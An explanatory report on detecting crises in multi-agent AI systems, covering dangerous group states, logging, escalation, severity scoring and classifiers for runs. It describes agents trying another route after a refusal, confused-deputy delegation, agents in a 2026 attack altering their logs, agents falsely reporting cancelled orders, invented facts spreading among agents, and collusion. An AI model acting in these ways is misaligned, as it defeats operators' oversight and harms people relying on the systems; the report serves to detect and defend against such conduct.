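# Detecting crises in multi-agent AI systems: classifiers, group monitoring and human escalation

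## What a crisis in a system of AI agents is

Crisis detection in multi-agent AI systems means noticing that a group of AI agents has entered a state in which serious harm is under way or likely unless someone intervenes, and noticing it early enough for the intervention to help. It draws on the older practice of running computer services, where engineers watch for faults, and on AI safety research, where researchers worry about what software may do with the access people give it. The phrase "crisis detection" is also used for chatbots that recognise suicidal or distressed users, but this report covers crises in the AI systems themselves.

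### Agents and their arrangements

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools. It might search a database, read the result, write a file and send a payment, choosing each step based on what happened in the last. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ordinary chatbots, and on software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from fixed pipelines, in which a language model fills in some of the steps but a programmer has set their order. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can handle more situations than a pipeline but is harder to predict. There is no consensus on what defines an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),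 guidance for companies from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator.

A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish. A trace is the record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A trace can also cover a whole system.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions or messages affect one another, by design or not. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by how agents interact, regardless of the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model count as a system if other participants can address each separately and the output of one can reach the other through a message, a shared memory, a vote or a delegated task. A single agent that consults five models internally is not a multi-agent system.

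Operators arrange agents in three main ways. In one, an orchestrator agent splits up the job, hands the parts to worker agents and assembles the results. The workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad split spoils all the work that follows.

In some multi-agent systems, agents exchange messages as peers, without a central agent. They discuss the problem, divide the work and hand parts of it to one another. This suits open-ended problems, but Reid and colleagues consider it prone to groupthink and to agents reinforcing one another's invented facts. People often call a large group of this kind a "swarm", as CBS News (2026) did in *What is an "AI swarm"* when describing the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

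Separate agents may also be connected only by a shared resource. A finance agent and an IT agent deployed by different departments may rarely exchange messages but still draw on the same budget, database or computing quota. This connection is easy to overlook because the two agents may not appear together on any diagram. Real systems mix all of these arrangements. IMDA adds another, a simple sequence in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input.

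### Anomaly, task failure and crisis

Suppose a clinic has five agents that buy supplies, one for each department. Each may spend up to 10,000 dollars a week without approval. All five pay from one account, which holds 40,000 dollars for the week. The managers thought this was plenty, because the agents spend about 30,000 dollars in total in an ordinary week.

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what is normal or specified, whether or not it is harmful. For example, a clinic's purchasing agent might order forty chairs instead of the usual four because the clinic is opening a new waiting room. If another agent cannot buy printer paper because the supplier's site is down, that is a task failure, which in this case is a minor inconvenience.

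Meanwhile, all five departments are having a busy week. By noon on Wednesday the agents have spent 29,000 dollars, and they are spending another 1,000 every working hour. At that pace the account will be empty on Thursday afternoon, and the pharmacy agent's insulin order, due on Friday, will not go through. This is a crisis, meaning a state of the system in which serious harm is under way or likely unless someone intervenes. Yet no agent has passed its limit, and every order except the printer paper has succeeded.

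*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to operate and maintain agent systems, defines "anomaly" more narrowly, as anything before, during or after execution that interrupts a task or keeps it from completing effectively. That definition suits an operator who mainly wants tasks completed, but it fits the clinic badly, because the clinic loses its money through orders that complete perfectly. The survey does list emergent behaviour, meaning system-level patterns that no single agent accounts for, as an anomaly, but calls it one of the less understood classes.

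### Why checking each agent can miss the danger

An auditor who checked the clinic's five agents one at a time would pass them all. Yang and colleagues state that a defence can only support claims about the interactions it can observe. A monitor with a local view may miss behaviour that spans several agents, passes through shared data or develops over a long trace. A wider view may reveal more of what happened, but it requires operators to trust one monitor with more sensitive information.

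The clinic's agents make no mistakes, but in other cases one agent makes a small mistake and the rest enlarge it. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent places rush orders for enough materials to make 105,000 units. The planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time the managers notice, the company has committed millions. A check on the procurement agent alone would miss the error, because its orders match the forecast.

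Good conduct by each agent does not rule out a crisis. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that agents which would not spread misinformation on their own may still take part in a cascade that amplifies a false belief. They therefore want safety researchers to study local exchanges between agents, how groups are configured and how whole populations change over time, as well as single agents with their tools. The paper is a manifesto for a research method, and its claim about harm rests largely on experiments on group behaviour in artificial settings.

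The opposite mistake is to blame interaction for every failure that occurs among several agents. Yang and colleagues suggest removing the relation between the agents and checking whether the problem changes. If it persists unchanged, interaction did not cause it. If it becomes less likely or less severe, interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the combination produced it. If the clinic's pharmacy agent had its own account, with its share of the money, the insulin order would go through, so the clinic's crisis comes from the combination. The comparison does not work for harms such as collusion, which can exist only between agents.

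Groups can also repair errors. In the factory example, a second agent that read the sales report itself might well have caught the misread chart. Reid and colleagues note that voting or averaging agents' answers can correct for one member's mistake. This works only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. Five fraud checkers that share a base model may all miss the same fraud, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

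It is hard to say how much the arrangement of agents affects the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations of model, task and arrangement. Its trace-based measure of error amplification, set at 1 for a single agent, was 17.2 for agents that worked separately while a program simply joined their outputs, and 4.4 where an orchestrator coordinated the work. The measure estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause, but the groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent. Amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other features of coordination.

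### From record to action

Responding to a dangerous state and ending it takes six steps: record, score, alert, review, decide and act. Wang and colleagues divide a similar process into four phases that engineers already use for conventional computer services: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. Using more steps helps because the human steps fail in their own ways.

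At the clinic, the record would hold the orders, the agents' messages and, most importantly, the balance of the shared account. If each department logs its own agent and nobody logs the balance, no later step can recover it. Records from agents are also less trustworthy than those from conventional software, because a language model wrote much of the text and nothing guarantees that it is correct. For example, an agent may report that it has cancelled an order that is still open.

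A detector is any method that turns such records into an alert or a score. If it assigns an action, a run or the state of a group to a category such as safe or unsafe, it is a classifier. A useful score for the clinic would be the number of working hours until the account empties. The detector raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold; without a threshold, somebody has to check the score to notice a problem. A detector that compares each agent's spending with its 10,000-dollar limit could have every record it needs and still rate the week as normal.

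Next, a person or a second AI model reviews the alert to judge whether the danger is real and where it comes from. Identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure is called failure attribution. At the clinic, no single agent caused the problem, which is useful to know before anyone switches off the agent with the biggest bill. If nobody reviews alerts, a false one can halt the insulin order, just as an empty account would. Careless review can lead to a true alert being dismissed. IMDA warns that people who must oversee agents continuously become prone to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without examining it.

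Escalation means passing the alert to a person or system with the authority to decide or stop. If a clerk spots the problem on Wednesday evening but cannot freeze the account, detecting it achieves nothing unless the clerk alerts someone who can act. Whoever has the authority must choose between pausing all five agents, lowering their limits, moving money into the account and letting the agents continue. The agents will keep buying if that person delays.

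The decision must then take effect, and do so in time. If a manager decides to pause purchases but the payment system keeps accepting the agents' orders, the decision changes nothing. Yang and colleagues observe that an intervention must come before the harm is irreversible, and agents can act too fast for oversight to catch each action before it does damage. The whole chain is also less reliable than any single step. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chain would work only 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power).

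### Measuring a detector

Suppose the clinic's managers run a detector over the records of 1,000 past working hours, then check by hand which of those hours were dangerous. The invented counts below group the hours by whether the detector flagged them and whether they were dangerous.

| | Dangerous hours | Harmless hours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
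| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four standard measures come straight from the table:

- Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5 per cent.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real failures: 16 of 65, or about 25 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real failures: 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent.

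A low false-positive rate does not guarantee high precision. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, but three out of four alerts are false because harmless hours outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. If dangerous hours were ten times rarer, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would drop to about 3 per cent.

The table does not show when the four missed hours occurred. They might be the first hours of four separate crises, each of which the detector caught an hour late, or most of a single crisis that it flagged only near the end. Recall is 80 per cent in both cases, so operators also need the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a dangerous state to the first alert about it. If the clinic's dangerous state began at noon on Wednesday, an alert one working hour later would leave 10,000 dollars in the account and ten working hours in which to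 act, while an alert after ten working hours would leave 1,000 dollars and one hour.

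## Choosing which dangerous states to watch for and what to record

The clinic's managers can tell that their crisis began at noon on Wednesday only if someone has decided that a nearly empty account is dangerous and recorded its balance every hour. Operators need to decide what counts as dangerous and what to record before the agents start work, because even a better detector added later can use only the records they kept.

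### Six dangerous states

The last column of this table gives the smallest unit of record in which the sign usually becomes visible.

| State | Visible sign | Record that shows it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the agent's authority | A call to a tool, account or site that the agent's written authority does not cover | Tool calls; identity and network logs | Action, or run if the pattern takes several steps |
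| Error passed from agent to agent | An unsupported figure or claim that reappears in one agent's output after another | Messages; origin of shared files | Group |
| Runaway loop or spending | Repeated calls without progress; money or computing use that outpaces the work | Timed tool calls; usage counts; balances | Run, or group if agents share a budget |
| Communication on an unapproved channel | One agent writes, and another reads, in a place not meant for messages | Shared-storage and network logs | Group |
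| Collusion | Agents that should compete or check one another start moving in step | Offers, decisions and messages from all sides | Group |
| Convergence on a harmful norm | A practice that nobody approved spreads and survives correction | Decisions and shared memory over weeks | Group |

Runaway loops are the most mundane of these states. An executive at JetStream, which sells tools for governing agents, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop than carrying out a grand cyberattack. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working deployments, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. Ordinary service monitoring can miss such failures. The software foundation AAIF says a run can loop for ten minutes and still finish without an error message. It also describes a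 marketing and sales agent that spent most of its budget pulling raw text into its working memory. Nobody saw the cause until someone counted the tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure a model's use.

Errors that spread between agents are harder to detect, because each agent receives something that looks like a fact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the contents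 while people repeatedly told them there were none. A log of messages alone would have missed much of this, because agents picked up the belief from the file without receiving any message.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence that no such error is spreading. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. They also cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, where a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. An operator who can examine only one stage closely should probably choose the first.

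To recognise an unapproved channel, an operator needs a list of approved ones. Almost any resource that one agent can write to and another can read may carry messages, so the list has to cover storage as well as chat. An unapproved channel matters even if the agents are only using it to divide up their work, because whatever they do on it next will also be missing from the message log.

Reid and colleagues define collusion as agents working for different owners converging on coordinated behaviour that their shared rules prohibit. The agents may discuss a strategy openly, signal covertly, or watch and copy one another. Suppose two suppliers' sales agents used to undercut each other for the clinic's business and now match every price rise within the hour. That is a reason to investigate, but the price of the raw material may have gone up for both suppliers. An investigator would need cost data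 and offers from both, and the clinic holds only the offers it received.

A harmful norm can grow out of sensible choices. Say the clinic's facilities agent finds that orders marked "urgent" arrive a day sooner, and notes this in the shared memory. The other agents start doing the same. Within a month the share of urgent orders has gone from 5 to 60 per cent, the supplier has stopped prioritising them, and the insulin arrives late. No single order looks odd, and a detector that uses the previous week as its baseline won't flag the small increases, so the operator needs a fixed baseline from before the practice began.

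### What a catalogue of task failures leaves out

Operators could save some of this work by using a ready-made list of failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known one, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces, which are records of agents at work, without a fixed list of categories. They noted what had gone wrong and grouped their notes until new traces stopped adding new kinds of failure. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The shares below are of the failures found when the researchers applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks, as reported in the version of the paper presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

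| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---:|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
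| Task verification | 24% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two annotators who agree on 94 cases in 100, where chance would give 50, score 0.44 / 0.50, or 0.88. A language model that labelled traces with the same definitions reached 0.77 against the human labels, which made it practical to label so many traces. The annotators had refined the definitions together, so an operator's own staff may agree less at first.

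The shares are less reliable than the categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* quotes 42, 37 and 21 per cent, from an earlier version of the MAST figures. Both versions give shares of failures on test tasks, so they don't measure how often something goes wrong in a live system.

The definition of failure matters more for crisis detection. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as failed when the agents missed the task's objective, which suits their purpose of finding out why groups of agents often do little better than single ones. But this definition leaves out the clinic's crisis, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues' definition of an anomaly does. Of the six dangerous states, MAST covers loops well, through its entries for repeated steps and not knowing when to stop. Its verification modes help to explain how errors get passed on, and its entry for disobeying a role overlaps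 with exceeding one's authority. It has no separate entries for collusion, unapproved channels or overspending by agents that succeed, though Cemri and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive.

Later work has found other gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which forecasting agents that sought consensus anchored on a midpoint, a failure that did not fit cleanly into any single MAST mode. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes MAST as a taxonomy of design-time failures, such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles, and argues that a system can have both these and silent failures in operation. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in agents' discussions more finely and lets one failure carry several labels, because causes interact. It too draws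 on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it misses problems in those that ended in a right one.

MAST is still a good starting list for quality problems. Researchers also use it to describe what their detectors cover, and *LumiMAS* (2025) does this for a system that monitors whole groups. For crises, the operator has to add the harms that a run can cause even when it succeeds. Scale AI tests companies' agents before launch, and its head of red-teaming told IT Brew that it begins each project with a list of about 15 kinds of harm, some general and some specific to the client. It then writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each one. The borderline examples are probably the most useful, because reviewers can use them to find out where they disagree before they have to judge an alert.

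### Writing down what an agent may do

Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." His term for the point at which an agent exceeds the authority it was given is the delegated-autonomy boundary. He expects companies that never write this boundary down to end up checking their agents against a vague sense of good behaviour.

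A list of permitted tools is a start. It misses one of the behaviours that Arora thinks monitors are particularly likely to overlook, which is an agent using an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended. The document therefore has to state the purpose as well. For the clinic's pharmacy agent it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep listed medicines above their minimum stock |
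| Tools and data | Order form; stock database, read only; public price lists of four suppliers; no patient records |
| Limits | 10,000 dollars a week; 4,000 dollars an order |
| Delegation | May ask the finance agent for the account balance; may not ask another agent to order or fetch anything else |
| After a refusal | If the service is down, retry once. If access is not permitted, stop and ask the owner |
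| Owner | Head pharmacist |

Software can check most of these lines directly, for example by comparing an order with a limit or a web address with a list. Checking the purpose requires judgement from a person or a classifier, but the written purpose gives them something definite to compare with the action. JetStream's executive gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tries to order computers. That order clearly doesn't match the agent's purpose, even if its payment tool would allow the purchase.

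Rules can also contradict each other. The chief executive of Coralogix, a monitoring company, gives the example of an agent that must not access personal data but must answer a user's question that requires it. He recommends writing down the reason for each rule and which one takes precedence. At the clinic, "keep stock above the minimum" and "spend no more than 10,000 dollars" will conflict in a bad flu week. If nobody has decided which rule takes precedence, the agent will choose, and there will be no basis for a detector to classify its choice as wrong.

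Written limits on an agent's authority are most easily lost when it delegates a task. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each handoff, so that the receiving agent gets only those its subtask needs and never more than the delegating agent holds. They also recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff. An agent that had approval to sign a contract on Monday may have lost it by Thursday, when the supplier replies.

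Even a perfect document for each of the five agents would not have protected the clinic, because the agents' combined spending limits exceed the account balance. The group needs its own document, with a line such as "until Friday's insulin order has gone through, the account must hold at least 3,000 dollars", and an owner who can act on all five agents.

### An agent that tries another route

In one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026, an agent was asked to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. When it could not access the Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Arora argues in The Indian Express that the system should have treated this sequence as a warning sign rather than background noise.

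Turning that advice into a check takes some care, because trying again is also what makes agents useful. Suppose the clinic's pharmacy agent wants a supplier's confidential contract prices, which only the finance agent may read:

| Time | Agent | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Pharmacy | Requests contract prices | Not permitted |
| 10:03 | Pharmacy | Requests contract prices | Not permitted |
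| 10:05 | Pharmacy | Messages the finance agent, asking for the prices | Delivered |
| 10:06 | Finance | Requests contract prices | Permitted |

The last line is an ordinary request from an agent that is allowed to make it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent with that permission to act on its behalf. Reid and colleagues write that language-model agents are especially prone to it because models generally do not learn to question the authority behind a request.

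A detector for this sequence can start by collecting every refusal, with the agent, the resource and the reason. It then sets aside refusals unrelated to permission, such as those caused by an outage or a mistyped address. For each remaining refusal, it looks for a later attempt to reach the same resource through a different account, address or tool, by the same agent or one that the agent has since contacted. It raises an alert if it finds such an attempt and the owner did not give approval in between.

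Each step depends on what the operator chose to record. If the log keeps only successful calls, it will omit the first two lines, which are needed to explain the fourth. If it records refusals without reasons, every outage at a supplier will produce alerts. The detector also has to recognise that two addresses lead to the same resource, which is easy for a price list with a catalogue number and much harder for websites that the clinic does not run.

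Some alerts will still be false. The finance agent may read the contract prices at about ten every morning, in which case the message at 10:05 changed nothing. The pharmacy agent might have responded to the refusal by finding the supplier's public price list, which its authority allows. The line about refusals settles such cases because it lets an agent use a different, permitted source but not look for another way into the forbidden one. Without that line, a reviewer of the Medicare case would have to guess whether "publicly available" covered the second route.

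To catch slow attempts, the operator should keep records of refused requests across runs and count them by agent and by resource. If an agent tries only once a day for two weeks, no single run will look suspicious.

### How bad, how reversible, how far

An operator with this check and thirty others needs a way to rank their alerts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report by researchers from companies, universities and civil society, names three factors that determine how much an agent needs real-time failure detection. The first is stakes, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Stakes are high for an agent that handles sensitive data or affects someone's health, and low for one that summarises documents. The second is reversibility, or how easily someone can undo the action. The report counts payments, deletions and sent messages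 as irreversible. The third is affordances, or what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and chains its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more subtle and cascading ways than one with a fixed set of tools.

The report applies these factors to agents, but they also work for alerts with one change. In a group, affordances matter mostly because of reach, meaning how many other agents, accounts and people a failure can affect. A simple scheme gives an alert one point each for high stakes, an irreversible action, and reach beyond one agent. No points means low severity, one means medium, and two or three mean high.

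| Alert at the clinic | High stakes | Irreversible | Wide reach | Severity |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| Agent repeats a failed search for printer paper | No | No | No | Low |
| Agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40; supplier accepts cancellations until tomorrow | No | No | Yes, shared account | Medium |
| Agent emails patient records to a supplier | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| Account will be empty before the insulin order | Yes | No, until Friday | Yes, all five agents | High |

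Counting points is crude because it gives every factor the same weight. A hospital might reasonably rate anything involving medicines as high, whatever the other answers. A problem can also become irreversible over time. In the chairs example, the same alert is worth two points tomorrow evening, so the software has to recalculate severity while an alert is open. Who gets called at each level, and how quickly, should also be decided in advance.

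Operators should score stakes by what an agent can reach as well as by its assigned task. The agent in the Medicare case was assigned to summarise public statistics, which sounds like low-stakes work. An alert after an irreversible action comes too late to prevent the harm, which is one reason Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before an action, during execution and across several steps.

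### Five kinds of record

Tool calls are the most important part of the log. Each entry should record the tool, the inputs, the result or refusal, the time and the cost. The software that executes the call should write the entry, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. Checks on spending and loops need little other data.

Messages between agents show how a mistake spread, but the text alone can mislead. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, but the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They suggest logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received, and replacing free text with forms, where software can easily catch an empty "departure airport" field.

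For shared storage, the useful facts to record are who created each file, what source it came from, who changed it and who has read it. In the AI Village, a record of each file's origin would have distinguished the empty file Sonnet made from a real list it had found.

Network and identity logs are recorded outside the agent's own software, so they can be used to check the other records. A connection in the network log with no matching tool call is worth investigating at any hour. Identity logs record which account made a request, so they lose most of their usefulness when agents share accounts. Reid and colleagues want each running copy of an agent to have its own identifier, linked to a responsible person, because five copies of one model otherwise look the same.

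A model's written reasoning is the most tempting record to rely on, but it is also the least dependable. Scale AI's testers look for places where a model acknowledges a rule and then finds a loophole, which can give warning before the model acts. But a model's reasoning does not always match what it then does, and the chief executive of Coralogix told IT Brew that his industry often cannot tell why an agent did something. Reid and colleagues still consider written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. They advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training, because models could learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. It makes sense to keep the reasoning where it exists but design the most important checks to work without it, as the check for a second route after a refusal already does.

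### Linking the records

The four lines about contract prices would start out in different places. The pharmacy agent's refused requests would be in the price database's log, the request to the finance agent in the message log, and the successful call under the finance account. To join them, software has to add common identifiers to every record.

The usual method, distributed tracing, comes from conventional computer services. When a job starts, the system gives it an identifier and attaches that identifier to every call, message and subtask that follows. Each step also gets its own number and records the number of the step that triggered it. An investigator can then start with the finance agent's request at 10:06, trace it back to the message at 10:05, and find the refusals under the same job. Times alone would not be enough, because many agents act at once and computers' clocks differ.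 The surrounding software should attach the identifiers, since a language model may drop or miscopy a long number.

Developers have to decide what to record before launch. *Observability for AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Seknametla, 2026) describes an agent that managed vendor registration, where the first report of a fault was a customer's complaint. The paper recommends capturing job identifiers and the context in the prompt before an agent goes into production, because agent systems otherwise discard the reasons for their decisions.

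Identifiers tend not to carry over from one company to another. If the supplier's sales agent gives the order a new number, neither firm can follow the whole sequence. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) call in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* for a shared format for what a trace should contain, such as the model, the tools and the data it accessed. They concede that agreement across the industry will take time.

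### What logging costs, and who may read the logs

If 1,000 agents each perform 200 steps an hour around the clock, they take 4.8 million steps a day. At 20 kilobytes a step, the log grows by 96 gigabytes a day. Saving everything the model had in view at each step, which for a long task might be 800 kilobytes of text, would add about 3.8 terabytes a day, forty times as much. Most of that is repeated text, so storing each passage once and referring to it afterwards saves much of the space.

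Reading the records can cost more than keeping them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorised activity covers 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than 500,000 dollars a day. Real-time analysis is also expensive. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations at one point added 23 per cent to the computing cost of running its models. The company cut this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and using the expensive analysis only on the small share it flagged.

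Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor agents in proportion to risk and to log selectively, citing network security, where engineers may record one data packet in every thousand. Such sampling needs care in crisis detection. For example, to detect that an agent was refused and then tried another route, the operator needs records of both the refusal and the later attempt. If the operator keeps one event in a thousand at random, the chance of having both is one in a million. It is safer to keep a brief record of every event (agent, job, tool, resource, result, cost) and sample only the bulky parts, such as full texts and reasoning. When sampling events is unavoidable, it is better to keep whole jobs than scattered events, so that the sequences stay intact. It also helps to hold everything for a few days, then delete most of it unless an alert has come in.

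Srikumar and Nguyen acknowledge the case for restricting agents instead of monitoring them, but argue that restrictions work against failures somebody predicted, and monitoring is for the rest. A clinic that had capped total spending at 37,000 dollars would not have needed a detector for this crisis.

A detailed log is also a privacy risk. If the pharmacy agent mentions a patient's name in a message, the log records it and every reviewer can read it. Telling agents to be discreet is not enough. Reid and colleagues cite tests on meeting summaries in which models leaked private information roughly 40 per cent of the time despite explicit instructions. One remedy is to give agents placeholders such as "patient 17" and let a separate program insert the real name at the last moment, which keeps the name out of both the messages and the log. However, a reviewer who sees only placeholders may not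 notice that two departments are ordering for the same patient. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log's format to specify from the start what it includes, who may see it and for how long.

Finally, the agents should have no way to change the log. The Indian Express reports that about a fifth of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to alter the logs of their actions. The collecting software should therefore run outside the agents' environment, under an account that no agent can use, and accept new entries without allowing anyone to edit old ones. A standard further protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code that a program computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Somebody has to keep a copy of the latest code in a separate place, or an intruder could recompute the whole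 chain. The records also need a second copy, because the codes cannot restore missing entries.

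## Classifiers that judge a single action or run

Once the records exist, the simplest thing to check is one agent's work. Some classifiers judge a single action, such as an order or a deleted file, and others judge a whole run. The difference matters because a run can go wrong without containing a step that looks wrong. Suppose the head pharmacist tells the clinic's pharmacy agent, "Get Friday's insulin for less if you can", and the agent does this on Wednesday:

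| Step | Action | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the insulin stock | Enough until Saturday |
| 2 | Compares the suppliers' public price lists | Usual supplier 3,000 dollars, another supplier 2,700 |
| 3 | Cancels Friday's order with the usual supplier | Cancelled |
| 4 | Orders the same amount from the cheaper supplier | Order received, stock to be confirmed |
| 5 | Reports that Friday's insulin will cost 300 dollars less, and ends the run | Report delivered |

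The agent is authorized to take all five steps, and each is routine. Together they leave the clinic with three days of insulin and no confirmed delivery. If the cheaper supplier has none, the clinic may run out at the weekend, and nobody is likely to check because the report sounds like good news.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks parts of a tool call against a written limit, such as the pharmacy agent's limit of $4,000 per order, and allows or blocks the call. Rules need no training data, run almost instantly and always produce the same result for the same input, so a reviewer can always find out why one was triggered. A rule can also be based on a count, for example to stop an agent that makes the same call ten times in a row.

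None of the clinic's rules fires on the insulin run. The head pharmacist could add one that forbids cancelling a medicine order until the replacement has a confirmed delivery date, which would catch step 3 in later runs. But people tend to think of such rules after the first accident. Rules also work badly for actions that are right or wrong depending on what somebody asked for. For example, an agent may delete a folder because the user wants it gone or only because it was in the way, and the second can do serious harm.

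### A language model as judge

An operator can have a second language model judge the agent's behaviour in light of the user's request. This model receives the written policy, the request and either the proposed action or the whole trace, and returns a verdict with a reason. The operator can set this up without labelled examples but needs some to measure how well it works. Every check requires a model call, which is slower and more expensive when the trace is long.

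Judges of this kind often misjudge whether an action is authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested models on 40 scenarios, presenting the same operation under four different authorisations. Results varied widely between models. On 24 test pairs, three models judged both members of the pair correctly 4, 20 and 23 times.

In the insulin run, a judge that receives only step 3 and the pharmacist's request will probably allow the cancellation, since buying elsewhere implies giving up the old order. If it receives the whole run, including the results, it has a good chance of detecting that the supplier has not confirmed the delivery promised in the report.

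### A model trained on labelled traces

A general judge identifies mistakes from the policy alone. Developers can instead train an existing model on many traces labelled normal or faulty, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. The hard part is getting the faulty traces, because real failures are scarce and somebody has to read each one to find the error.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, manufactured theirs. They started from 37,625 successful runs in AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical surroundings. A model filtered out the runs with unsound reasoning, which left 34,436. In each of these the researchers chose a step, usually in the middle, and spoiled it in one of three ways:

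- They caused a task failure by inserting a flawed thought, a wrong tool or an invalid input.
- They made the run inefficient by adding a loop or detour that did not change the outcome.
- They made the task impossible, or already finished, and had the agent carry on regardless.

A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the error. The researchers knew which step they had altered, so every run came with a label. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled type of error in 96.2 per cent of them and with its location in 94.5 per cent.

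Liu and colleagues used nine-tenths of this material to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to output a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. They compared the trained model, which they call TrajAD, with four models that were given only a prompt, including Qwen3-4B without this training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Step located |
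|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.78 | 28.46 | 30.65 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.64 | 64.66 | 64.20 | 9.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.16 | 69.60 | 67.90 | 5.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.07 | 68.97 | 70.43 | 5.54 |
| TrajAD | 82.90 | 82.49 | 81.81 | 53.75 |

The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs. To earn credit in the last column, a model had to give the exact step and describe the error in words similar to the true description. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5 per cent on the step number alone, often without identifying the actual error.

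TrajAD is thus much better at recognising a faulty run than at locating the error. Locating the error matters because Liu and colleagues want software to run the check every few steps, halt the agent when it finds an error and return to the state just before that error. In the insulin run, the error is step 3. If the classifier pointed to step 4, the rollback would undo the new order but leave the old one cancelled, so the clinic would have no order.

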